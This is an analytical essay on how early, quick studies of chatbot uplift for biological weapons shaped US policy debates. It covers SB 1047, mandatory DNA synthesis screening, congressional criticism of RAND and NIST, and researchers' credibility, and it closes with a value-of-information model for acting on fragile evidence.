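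The department's conclusion fits the null results, but it would have made sense even without the RAND and OpenAI studies, because the department expected good evidence before it would support restrictions. RAND's study was of limited use for a decision about open-weight models because its chatbots had safeguards. OpenAI's unrestricted version of GPT-4 was a closer match to those models.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 a month later. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against "critical harms", including mass casualties from biological weapons. Its supporters did not have to show that existing chatbots provided uplift, because the bill mainly targeted larger, future models. Opponents objected to that focus. Lofgren, who had been wary of licensing in 2023, said the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable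 ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope, because it selected models by cost and size regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. A larger trial of biological uplift would not have answered that objection. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are developing. This could be read as a demand for better uplift studies, although he did not mention any in his veto message.

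In both cases, the people who wanted restrictions had to prove their case, and no published study gave them a strong positive result. That lack probably mattered more than the two null results, because officials who need convincing before they act do not need evidence of safety to do nothing.

### The industry letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. Manufacturers would have to check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate before shipping an order. They would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace anything the screening missed.

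The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) makes cautious claims about AI. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", which fairly describes the trials since 2025. They based their concern on the trend, particularly on written tests in which AI systems outscored virologists. They did not mention any uplift trial, although Active Site's had been public since February.

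Others repeated the letter's warning without its caution about the evidence. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, covered the letter under a headline about AI making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, quoted the signatories in a letter to the White House science office dated 24 June (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He included their statement about the "real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode, but left out their remark about mixed evidence in the sentence before. He also cited two studies of AI tools that design molecules, neither of which measured how much AI helps a person carry out a task.

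### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Some wanted help with grant applications, others with planning experiments or designing molecules. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, although in one case the operator was back within days. The company did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It stressed that they were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm, because the same research can also lead to vaccines and treatments.

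Anthropic argued that evaluations can show what a model can do, but not that anyone would use it to develop weapons. Uplift studies do have this limitation, because RAND and OpenAI gave their participants a malicious task and so could not measure how many people would choose one themselves. The five cases show that some scientists seek AI help with research that worries biosecurity specialists and are willing to evade restrictions to get it.

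The cases do not measure uplift, however, because nobody knows how far these scientists would have got without Claude. In one case, Anthropic's filters had blocked all the requests that first drew its attention. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic did not treat the cases as a sign that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. The company also chose them as its most notable and novel examples, so they do not show how common such use is.

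These users were trained scientists, at least some with institutional backing, so legislators can learn little about them from Active Site's null result for beginners.

### Does observed misuse persuade lawmakers more?

There are reasons to expect early evidence to change policy. A legislator can understand an account of a blocked grant application without knowing what a confidence interval is. Volz wrote in the *New York Times* report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that biological misuse had attracted less attention than some other dangers of AI, partly because most earlier examples came from research settings. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who read Anthropic's report before publication, told Volz that the report provided real-world evidence for existing concerns.

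Another early reader, the former assistant defence secretary Andrew Weber, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic had not made that claim, because it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Weber wanted to limit the most capable tools to trusted researchers. His reaction suggests that people can exaggerate real cases as easily as experiments, and outsiders can't correct the account when the company withholds the details.

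But Monarez and Weber are former officials, so their reactions do not show what current legislators think. Bettelheim and Owens reported growing calls for the government to review new models, in place of voluntary consultations with AI companies. But they linked the renewed attention to warnings from Anthropic insiders, in the same week, that AI could destroy humanity. Many specialists were already worried. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts published that month, 70 per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Observed misuse may well influence policy more than uplift studies do, but three months later no bill or vote is clearly based on Anthropic's cases.

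The best-documented change so far comes from a company, Anthropic, which named the evidence behind its decision. When it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it explained that better scores on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic scientific education. A government could make its use of uplift studies equally clear by publishing the same kind of explanation with each rule.

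### Screening DNA orders

In 2023, Soice and colleagues recommended screening every order for synthetic DNA, and the executive order took up screening a few months later. The timing alone is not enough to credit the classroom exercise, because companies had begun to organise voluntary safeguards long before people worried about chatbots.

| Date | Step towards screening |
|---|---|
| 2009 | DNA manufacturers form a consortium to develop voluntary safeguards |
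| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 calls for a federal screening framework |
| 1 April 2024 | Ten members of Congress urge the White House to issue the framework |
| Late April 2024 | The White House science office publishes it |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| May 2025 | A new order gives the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework |
| February 2026 | Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduce a bill to make screening mandatory |
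| June 2026 | AI companies and DNA manufacturers ask Congress to act |

The April 2024 letter is a good test of whether support for screening depended on uplift studies, because its signers wrote it two months after the null results. According to Akin Gump's *Bicameral Letter Issued to OSTP Director on Establishing Biosecurity Guardrails* (2024), the ten signers were evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. Two of them, Haley Stevens and Rich McCormick, had questioned witnesses at the House hearing in June 2023 without raising biological weapons. The text from Representative Brownley's office (2024) does cite a think-tank report on AI and biological weapons, so concern about AI was part of the background. But screening protects against attackers whether they learned from a textbook or a chatbot, so a null result for chatbots does not remove the reason for screening.

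The White House published the framework within weeks of this letter, but the executive order had set a 180-day deadline, which fell in late April. The science office may not have needed the ten members' urging.

By 2026, screening had supporters who disagreed about much else in AI policy. The signatories of the June letter wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They included Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the hackathon paper, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism of exaggerated AI claims. The congressional commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), promoted the letter in its newsletter. California legislators are considering a similar requirement in Assembly Bill 1864, but one signatory argued in The Scientist for a single federal standard because customers could easily get around differing state rules.

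Mandatory screening had broad support, but the Cotton–Klobuchar bill was still moving slowly through Congress. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the June letter, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Ossoff pointed out that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed more than 400 days after the May 2025 order. Doubts about uplift studies cannot explain that delay, because the case for screening never depended on those studies.

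## Did quick studies cost researchers credibility with legislators?

DNA screening has support from people who disagree about uplift studies, but rules for chatbots depend much more on whether legislators believe the researchers who test the chatbots. The best-documented sign of distrust is a December 2023 letter in which members of Congress criticised AI safety research and cited RAND's interim report as an example. Their complaint was narrower than an accusation that RAND had rushed out a false alarm.

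### The letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House science committee wrote to the director of NIST. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office the next day, lists them as Frank Lucas, Zoe Lofgren, Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Foushee. Lucas chaired the committee, Lofgren led its Democrats, and the other four held the equivalent positions on two subcommittees. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had testified to the committee six months earlier.

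The members were writing about NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which was going to pay outside organisations for research, and they asked for a briefing on how the institute would choose those organisations. Politico gave the background that month in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. According to a spokesperson for Lucas, NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The agency told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

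The members were worried about who would get the money. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They also complained that researchers disagreed about basic definitions, hid behind secrecy and failed to provide evidence for their claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that the members did not want NIST to pay for evaluation methods that lacked validity.

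Some of this criticism was fair to the biological evidence of 2023. Many of the citations that 1a3orn traced that autumn led back to one classroom exercise, and Anthropic had published its conclusions without scores. But most of the members' examples were not about biology. One concerned the claim that language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow, which other researchers had disputed on statistical grounds.

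In the best-known sentence of the letter, the members wrote that "this work should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". "This work" refers to NIST's own work on making AI systems trustworthy. In the next sentence, the members warned that developing good tests for successive generations of language models could take years. They were telling an agency with deadlines of a few months to take its time. They did not accuse RAND or anyone else of hurrying a study, although the quotation is easy to read that way out of context.

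A footnote cites RAND's report as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. According to Politico, the members objected only to the lack of peer review and did not call the findings false. They wrote 42 days before RAND published its comparison of teams with and without a chatbot, so they could hardly have blamed RAND for raising an alarm that its data later did not support.

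### RAND's answer

RAND disputed the description. After Politico published its article, RAND spokesperson Erin Dick said that the committee had misrepresented the report and that the report had gone through the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review. She said the research it cited had also been peer reviewed. Politico updated the article to include her response.

The two sides were probably using the term differently. A journal's editor chooses independent reviewers and can reject the paper, whereas RAND organises the review of its own reports and publishes them itself. RAND's review can be thorough, but outsiders have to trust RAND to run it properly, and the members wanted research that did not depend on such trust. RAND's answer therefore corrects the impression that nobody had checked the report, but it does not show that the report had passed the kind of review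 the members meant.

A journal's reviewers might well have asked RAND to wait for the missing comparison with the internet-only teams, but neither kind of review would have supplied it.

### Money and the executive order

Politico's story about the letter focused largely on RAND's connections. The members had not named the two groups that NIST wanted to fund. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, told Politico that RAND was one of them and that members and staff disliked the choice because of RAND's funding and its growing interest in existential risks from AI. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's declined to comment.

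The funding came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that 1a3orn had traced through the policy paper's citations. The foundation is prominent in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the interim report. The foundation had also given $5.5 million earlier that year. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts. Politico did not report that any of this money had paid for the biological study.

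According to Politico, senior RAND staff had also given extensive input on Executive Order 14110, the policy that created the institute. RAND now seemed likely to receive money under an order it had advised on, without having to compete for it. That would look bad to an oversight committee even if every study involved were excellent, so the letter is a poor test of how legislators react to quick research.

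The same connections angered Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a September 2024 letter, he demanded that Matheny explain RAND's part in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section on AI safety, although a RAND spokesperson had described their work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also listed RAND's links to AI companies and its $16 million from Open Philanthropy, and accused RAND of supporting government censorship of social media. He objected to RAND's influence and politics, and did not criticize the design of the biological study.

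This hostility has lasted. The Washington Examiner was still asking Matheny for comment about these networks in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, written after Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* describes similar suspicion within NIST in 2024 about whom the institute might hire. Better statistics would not have removed this suspicion. Weak evidence may still have made it worse, because critics who already distrust a funder can use flaws in the research it supports, such as the lack of a control group, against it.

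### How others used the criticism

NIST's request for public advice on the executive order gave critics an early chance to use the members' letter. The research institute Data & Society replied twelve days after SecureBio and opened its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) with the letter. It told NIST that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity, and it wanted the agency to build agreement on sounder ones.

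Lofgren used the argument again that summer to oppose SB 1047, the California bill on the most expensive AI models. In a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August 2024, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create harmful weapons. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight House Democrats from California made a similar case to Governor Newsom on 15 August.

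Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly. They repeated the 2023 sentence about disagreement over "scope, taxonomies, and definitions" almost word for word and concluded that such a restrictive law lacked an evidentiary basis. They did not mention RAND. This is the clearest sign that the 2023 criticism lasted, at least with Lofgren, and became a general argument that AI safety research was too immature to support legislation.

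They proposed instead that the federal government control the physical tools needed to make chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio's researchers had long asked for a similar measure, DNA screening. Lofgren could therefore doubt the evidence on chatbots and still agree with these researchers about part of the remedy.

Wiener (2024), the bill's author, took the opposite view in his reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, where he called the risks well documented. He cited Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and quoted Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who had co-written both the classroom paper and the hackathon paper, on the danger of new pathogens. Amodei's warning had rested on expert judgement that outsiders could not check, but Wiener still relied on it a year later.

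Neither Lofgren nor Wiener mentioned the controlled comparisons by RAND and OpenAI, which had been public for more than six months. The null results would have helped Lofgren, though Wiener could have pointed out how little they ruled out. Lofgren instead cited an academic paper on open models and a Commerce Department report to support her claim about missing evidence. The exchange suggests that legislators choose experts who fit a position they already hold. If so, a weak study does little harm to researchers' credibility with allies and gives opponents one more argument.

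### Who kept a seat at the table?

Officials mostly kept consulting the researchers after the early studies, which suggests that the studies did not seriously damage the researchers' standing.

NIST published the first members of its AI safety consortium on 7 February 2024, less than eight weeks after the letter. They included RAND, SecureBio, Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific (NIST, 2024). Membership carried little prestige, since the New York Public Library and a seed company also joined. By October 2026, NIST's list still included RAND and Anthropic but no longer included SecureBio. NIST does not explain the change, and organisations leave such groups for many reasons.

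In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, whose research partners had worried the six members, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after their release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). But the institute needed the companies' cooperation to test those models, so the agreements are weak evidence that it trusted their earlier claims.

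Congress also continued to receive Anthropic's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members that was updated on 16 November 2026, describes the company's report on misuse and its proposals for regulation, and includes Anthropic's caveat that the company was not alleging harmful intent. The briefing records that the White House finally issued a new national policy on DNA screening on 5 November. The briefing does not mention RAND or SecureBio, but it covers a broad subject in a few pages.

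SecureBio's researchers kept an audience in California. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), a slide deck dated 27 May 2025, is on the website of the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee. Esvelt notes that he was speaking for himself and not for MIT. The slides do not name an occasion, but their place on the committee's site suggests that he presented them to its members or staff.

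Esvelt addressed the null results on one slide, where he responded to the possible objection that the measured uplift was small by saying that this was "(arguably) true" in early 2024. He argued that models had improved since then. He suggested that people were not yet misusing them more because the models still made too many errors and users were not yet skilled at getting good answers. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years, and proposed safety tests with public reports, whistleblower protection, and liability.

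He also acknowledged the hackathon's weaknesses, though not in the main presentation. On an extra slide after the invitation to ask questions, he noted that it had no internet-only control group. (That slide lists 20 participants, while the paper reported 17.) On another extra slide, he made the fair point that OpenAI's study neither established an increase nor ruled one out.

Invitations to testify before Congress are harder to interpret. In December 2025, Pannu testified for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and biology (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Legislators were evidently still willing to listen to biosecurity researchers, but Pannu was not an author of the 2023 exercises, so her invitation does not show how legislators regarded the people who were.

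Funding from other sources is even weaker evidence about credibility with legislators. Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after the letter, including with $6 million recorded in its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *SecureBio AI* (2026). Both organisations could afford to continue working, but support from a private foundation that already shared their concerns is not a good guide to opinion in Congress.

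### What experiments show about trust

Psychologists have tested more directly how people react when scientists admit uncertainty or turn out to be wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a written statement showing that it was uncertain.

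People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly because of the verbal statements. This suggests that researchers would lose very little trust by printing a confidence interval in an uplift study, and may lose more by vaguely warning that results are "preliminary". RAND's caveat in October 2023 was verbal because RAND had no comparison from which to calculate a range.

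Failed replications, in which repeating a study does not reproduce its result, do more damage. Anvari and Lakens (2018), in *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, divided 1,129 mostly European participants into four groups. One was a control group. The second read that many psychological findings had failed to replicate, the third also read criticism of common research practices, and the fourth read all of this plus proposed reforms. All three informed groups trusted past psychology research less than the control group did.

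Only the people who had read about the reforms trusted future research significantly less than the control group did. The three informed groups did not differ significantly from one another, so this does not show that reading about the reforms lowered their trust. It does suggest that a promise to do better will not quickly repair trust.

Individual scientists seem to have more control over their reputations than a whole discipline does. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers about imaginary scientists. Respondents cared more about how a scientist pursued knowledge and responded to a replication than about whether the original result was true. They also thought better of a scientist with boring but certain results than of one with exciting but uncertain results.

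If legislators think the same way, the hackathon author helped the team's credibility by conceding that a control group would have made the paper more rigorous. The SecureBio researchers also helped it by acknowledging the null results to NIST within days.

None of these three studies was designed to sample legislators, who have party loyalties, staff who read the footnotes, and opponents eager to point out a mistake. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a short text, so they reveal little about trust over several years of hearings and reports.

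*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they valued studies with larger samples more. Municipalities whose mayors were told about good evidence for sending reminder letters to taxpayers became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Elected officials can evidently recognise sample size as a sign of rigour and act on research. The experiments do not show what happens to a researcher's standing when a result that officials have acted on turns out to be wrong.

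### When reassurance goes out of date

Someone who cites a null result as proof that chatbots are safe may also look foolish when a better model appears, even if the study was correct about the model it tested. This is likely, because models change quickly. OpenAI's null result for GPT-4 dates from January 2024. By May 2025, according to Esvelt's slides, the company had raised its own rating of biological risk to "moderate" because its models had improved.

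RAND announced its null result in January 2024. On December 31, 2025, it published a paper in which it argued that models from 2024 could already guide a would-be attacker, and warned that flawed safety assessments may create "a false sense of security". Active Site reported its null result seven weeks later. These statements are compatible because they concern different models and tasks, but a busy legislator could easily conclude that the experts had changed their minds twice.

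Officials who dated their conclusions are less likely to lose credibility when the evidence changes. The Commerce Department's conclusion about open-weight models applied only to the evidence available in July 2024, and Lofgren kept that qualification when she cited its report to Wiener. The department therefore does not have to withdraw anything when a later study finds more uplift. Lofgren's own statement that there was little evidence of harm was also reasonable when she made it, and would damage her credibility only if she kept repeating it after the evidence had changed.

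Legislators may also stop listening if the danger always seems to be a few years away, and they might do so just as the warnings become accurate. Amodei's forecast to the Senate in July 2023 covered the next two to three years, which ended in July 2026. The trials published by then do not show that chatbots can take a beginner through the whole process. However, he spoke of a risk, not a certainty, and no trial has tested the newest models in a laboratory. Esvelt's forecast of one to three years, made in May 2025, runs until 2028.

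Lost credibility with legislators is a plausible risk, but so far an undocumented one. Legislators who trusted the null results of 2024 and researchers who published them do not appear to have lost standing as a result.

### How strong is the evidence of lasting harm?

There is good evidence of short-term damage to credibility. In a letter, six legislators with authority over NIST cited RAND's report as an example of poor practice, and RAND had to defend the report in the press while it may have been hoping for a NIST grant. It is unclear whether the letter lost RAND the grant, because NIST had not announced the award and said afterwards that it was considering a competition.

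The evidence of lasting harm is weak. Eight months later, Lofgren still made the wider argument about immature science, but she did not mention RAND, and she had other objections to SB 1047. Cruz attacked RAND for its politics and funding. Officials continued to work with Anthropic. SB 1047's author quoted Esvelt, and a California committee put Esvelt's slides on its website. No critic in Congress is on record as having stopped trusting a research group because it published too soon.

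Lost credibility, however, is hard to see from outside. Committees do not announce whom they decided not to invite, and staff who stop reading an organisation's reports have no reason to mention it. Researchers who remained visible may also have kept their access because they had powerful allies or because officials had few other specialists to ask. The record is therefore consistent with some unreported loss of trust, but not with a general collapse.

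Speed is also hard to separate from the other things critics disliked. The hackathon was quick, but adding a control group would have taken little extra time. Anthropic spent six months on its tests and was criticised for secrecy. RAND's study was well designed, but its interim report was criticised over peer review and the organisation's connections. In each case the researchers had given sceptics something specific to object to, and waiting a few months would have removed much of the problem only in RAND's case.

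## When is quick, fragile evidence worth giving to policymakers?

Researchers who wait for a better study avoid some criticism, but officials may then have to decide without any study. Whether a quick result is worth giving them depends on what they would do with it. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much a study improves a decision on average. Health economists use the idea to choose which medical research to fund. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* uses caesarean sections as an example. It costs money to study which mothers and babies benefit from the operation, and it also costs money to operate on the wrong patients.

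A study has value for a policy decision only if at least one of its possible results would change that decision. Even an original and alarming study has no such value if officials would do the same thing whatever it found.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from any real chatbot. Officials are deciding whether to require a precaution, such as stricter filters, for a new chatbot. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that it gives attackers dangerous help. The precaution costs 20 units whether or not the risk is real, and it averts a loss of 100 if the risk is real. Acting pays when:

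probability that the risk is real × 100 > 20

The precaution is therefore worth taking only if the probability is above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, half the cost of the precaution. Without further evidence, officials should leave the chatbot alone.

Now suppose that researchers run an uncontrolled exercise, in which everyone has the chatbot. It raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the risk is real, but also in 40 per cent of cases where the risk is not real, because nobody checks whether participants could have found the same material online. Out of 1,000 chatbots like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the exercise would raise an alarm for 80 of them. It would also raise an alarm for 360 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 80 of the 440 alarms, or 18 per cent, would be correct.

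The alarm nearly doubles the probability of danger, to 18 per cent, but that is still below the 20 per cent threshold for acting. Officials should do nothing whether or not the exercise raises an alarm, so it has no value for this decision. If they took the alarm at face value and acted, the average loss would rise from 10 to 10.8, and they would have done better without the exercise.

A quick controlled study has a comparison group, which cuts its false alarms to 20 per cent. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so the probability after an alarm is 31 per cent and officials should act. Its value follows from the average loss per chatbot:

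- precautions after an alarm: 260 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 5.2
- dangerous chatbots that the study misses: 20 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 2.0

The study reduces the total from 10 to 7.2, so it is worth 2.8. By the same calculation, a slow trial that detects 90 per cent of real risks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of other cases is worth 6.3. A perfect study would be worth 8.

| Study | Alarm if the risk is real | Alarm if it is not | Probability of danger after an alarm | Value |
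|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled exercise | 80% | 40% | 18% | 0 |
| Quick controlled study | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Slow trial, if it arrives in time | 90% | 5% | 67% | 6.3 |

A slow trial that misses the policy window is worth nothing for this decision, so a team that can do only one of the two studies should multiply the trial's 6.3 by the chance that it arrives in time. The result falls below the quick study's 2.8 once the chance of missing the window is more than about 56 per cent. That chance is much higher for a committee hearing announced a week ahead, but it may never get that high for a law that regulators will enforce for years.

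The uncontrolled exercise falls only slightly short of being useful. If officials had initially put the risk at 12 per cent instead of 10, an alarm would have raised their estimate just past the threshold, and the exercise would have been worth 0.6. The quick controlled study becomes worthless if their initial estimate is below about 6 per cent. Two officials who disagree about the initial risk can therefore disagree about whether a study is useful, even if they interpret its results the same way.

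Nobody knows how often uncontrolled exercises raise false alarms, which is a serious practical objection to using them for policy. Finding out would require repeating many such exercises with a control group and comparing the answers. With a controlled study, an official can at least estimate the error rates from the study's size and significance threshold.

OpenAI's study of early 2024 shows how much the significance threshold matters. Under the assumptions used earlier for its expert group, a one-sided test would detect a true gain of 0.88 points 46 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If a gain of that size were dangerous and everything else stayed as in the example, the study would be worth 2.8, the same as the quick controlled study. Correcting for 50 comparisons makes false alarms much rarer, but it also cuts the chance of detection to about 5 per cent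 and the study's value to 0.4, so officials would learn almost nothing from it.

### The price of a false alarm

So far, the example treats a false alarm as an unnecessary precaution and nothing more. But officials who discover the mistake may pay less attention next time. If each false alarm costs k units in future influence, the quick controlled study is worth less, because it raises a false alarm in 18 per cent of all cases (20 per cent of the 90 per cent where there is no danger):

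value = 2.8 − 0.18k

This reaches zero when k is about 15.6, roughly three-quarters of the cost of the precaution. False alarms reduce the slow trial's value much less, because they occur in only 4.5 per cent of all cases. As the cost of a false alarm rises, researchers should be more certain that the slow trial would arrive too late if they are to choose the quick study.

| Cost of each false alarm (k) | Value of the quick controlled study | The quick study is better if the trial's chance of missing the window is above |
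|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 15.6 | 0 | Never |

The uncontrolled exercise does not improve the decision, and it produces a false alarm in 36 per cent of all cases, so any loss of trust makes its value negative.

The evidence that early uplift studies did lasting damage to researchers' standing is weak, so nobody can estimate k reliably. It should count a loss of influence only when that loss leads officials to ignore a correct warning later, perhaps one from a group that had nothing to do with the original mistake. If a group's alarms are usually wrong, officials who stop listening to it will make better decisions, and only the group is worse off.

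The formula also leaves out false reassurance. The uncorrected version of OpenAI's test would miss more than half of real dangers, so a null result should lower the officials' estimate only from 10 to about 6 per cent. If researchers present such a result as proof of safety and a better study contradicts it, they may lose as much trust as they would after a false alarm.

### Lifting a precaution and undoing a release

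In the example, officials decide once. Real officials can often change their minds when better evidence arrives, which makes weak evidence more useful.

Suppose the slow trial is certain to finish, but only halfway through the period officials are worried about. In each half, the precaution costs 10 and, if the risk is real, averts a loss of 50. If officials can lift the precaution, they can follow the quick study in the first half and the trial in the second. The two studies together are worth 4.55, compared with 3.15 for waiting for the trial alone, so the quick study adds 1.4.

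If officials cannot lift the precaution, a false alarm at the start commits them to it for both halves. Acting on the quick study's alarm is then worth 3.16 in total, practically the same as waiting for the trial. The quick study therefore adds almost nothing when the precaution is permanent, even though it is just as accurate as when the precaution can be lifted.

Health agencies face the same choice with new treatments. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*, a paper on health technology assessment, explains that value-of-information methods can indicate whether to do research before adopting a treatment or while it is in use. Adopting an AI rule while research continues makes most sense when the rule is easy to withdraw.

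Sometimes nobody can undo the release of an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites can take down an open-weight model, which deters many casual misusers, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot make everyone install a repaired version.

In the example, suppose that officials can delay an open release until the trial reports, at a cost of 10. If they allow the release now and the risk is real, they lose the full 100, because the trial's result comes too late to help. With p as the probability that the risk is real, the expected losses are:

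- release now: 100p
- delay, then follow the trial: 10 + 0.5 + 13.5p

The last two terms cover losses in the second half of the period, from withholding the model after an alarm and from dangers that the trial misses. The two options are equal when p is about 12 per cent, so a delay makes sense at a much lower probability than the earlier 20 per cent.

| | Model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
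|---|---|---|
| A temporary precaution pays above | 20% | About 12% |
| Value of the uncontrolled exercise | 0 | 2.3 |
| Value of the quick controlled study | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The uncontrolled exercise, worthless before, now has some value because its 18 per cent figure is enough to justify a delay. Delaying keeps open the option of choosing differently once more is known, which releasing the model would give up. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping this option has a "quasi-option value" when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain.

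This is the strongest argument for taking the exercises of 2023 seriously despite their flaws, but it depends on conditions that often fail. One is that somebody runs the trial. Otherwise the delay becomes a ban, and the threshold returns to 20 per cent. Another is that the delay does little harm. Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models let researchers with little money study and adapt advanced AI, and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices. If losing those benefits doubled the harm of withholding the model, the threshold would rise to about 27 per cent, and the uncontrolled exercise would again be worthless.

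A delay also prevents little harm if people can already download a similar model, so many analysts judge an open release by its marginal risk, as the Commerce Department did in 2024. But Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series may add only a little risk and look acceptable, while the total becomes substantial.

Similarly, the METR post on the Active Site trial suggests that periodic trials could be enough for models on a company's own servers, because the company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The post does not extend this reasoning to releases that nobody can roll back. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters can take months to develop. Having safeguards ready makes early evidence more useful, because companies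 can act on it right away.

Officials can also choose an option between release and delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful and that nobody can scale back once it has grown. People learn about it partly by using it more widely, which risks making harm permanent, and partly by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company in the model knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain more than its share.

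Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that a regulator can get the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. The guarantee still holds if a company grows more slowly than the limit, since that leaves more room to stop later. For uplift studies, this suggests that the regulator should adjust the limit a little after a quick result and more after a strong one. Open weights fit this scheme badly because one public release makes the model available to everyone. A developer can first release the model to progressively larger groups, but the final public release still expands access all at once.

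### How much proof should a rule require?

People who have studied the same uplift evidence disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should demand. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The strongest argument for giving policymakers quick evidence is that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft and negotiate. Waiting for settled evidence has its own risks, because by the time a legislature has it, few people will still use the models it describes.

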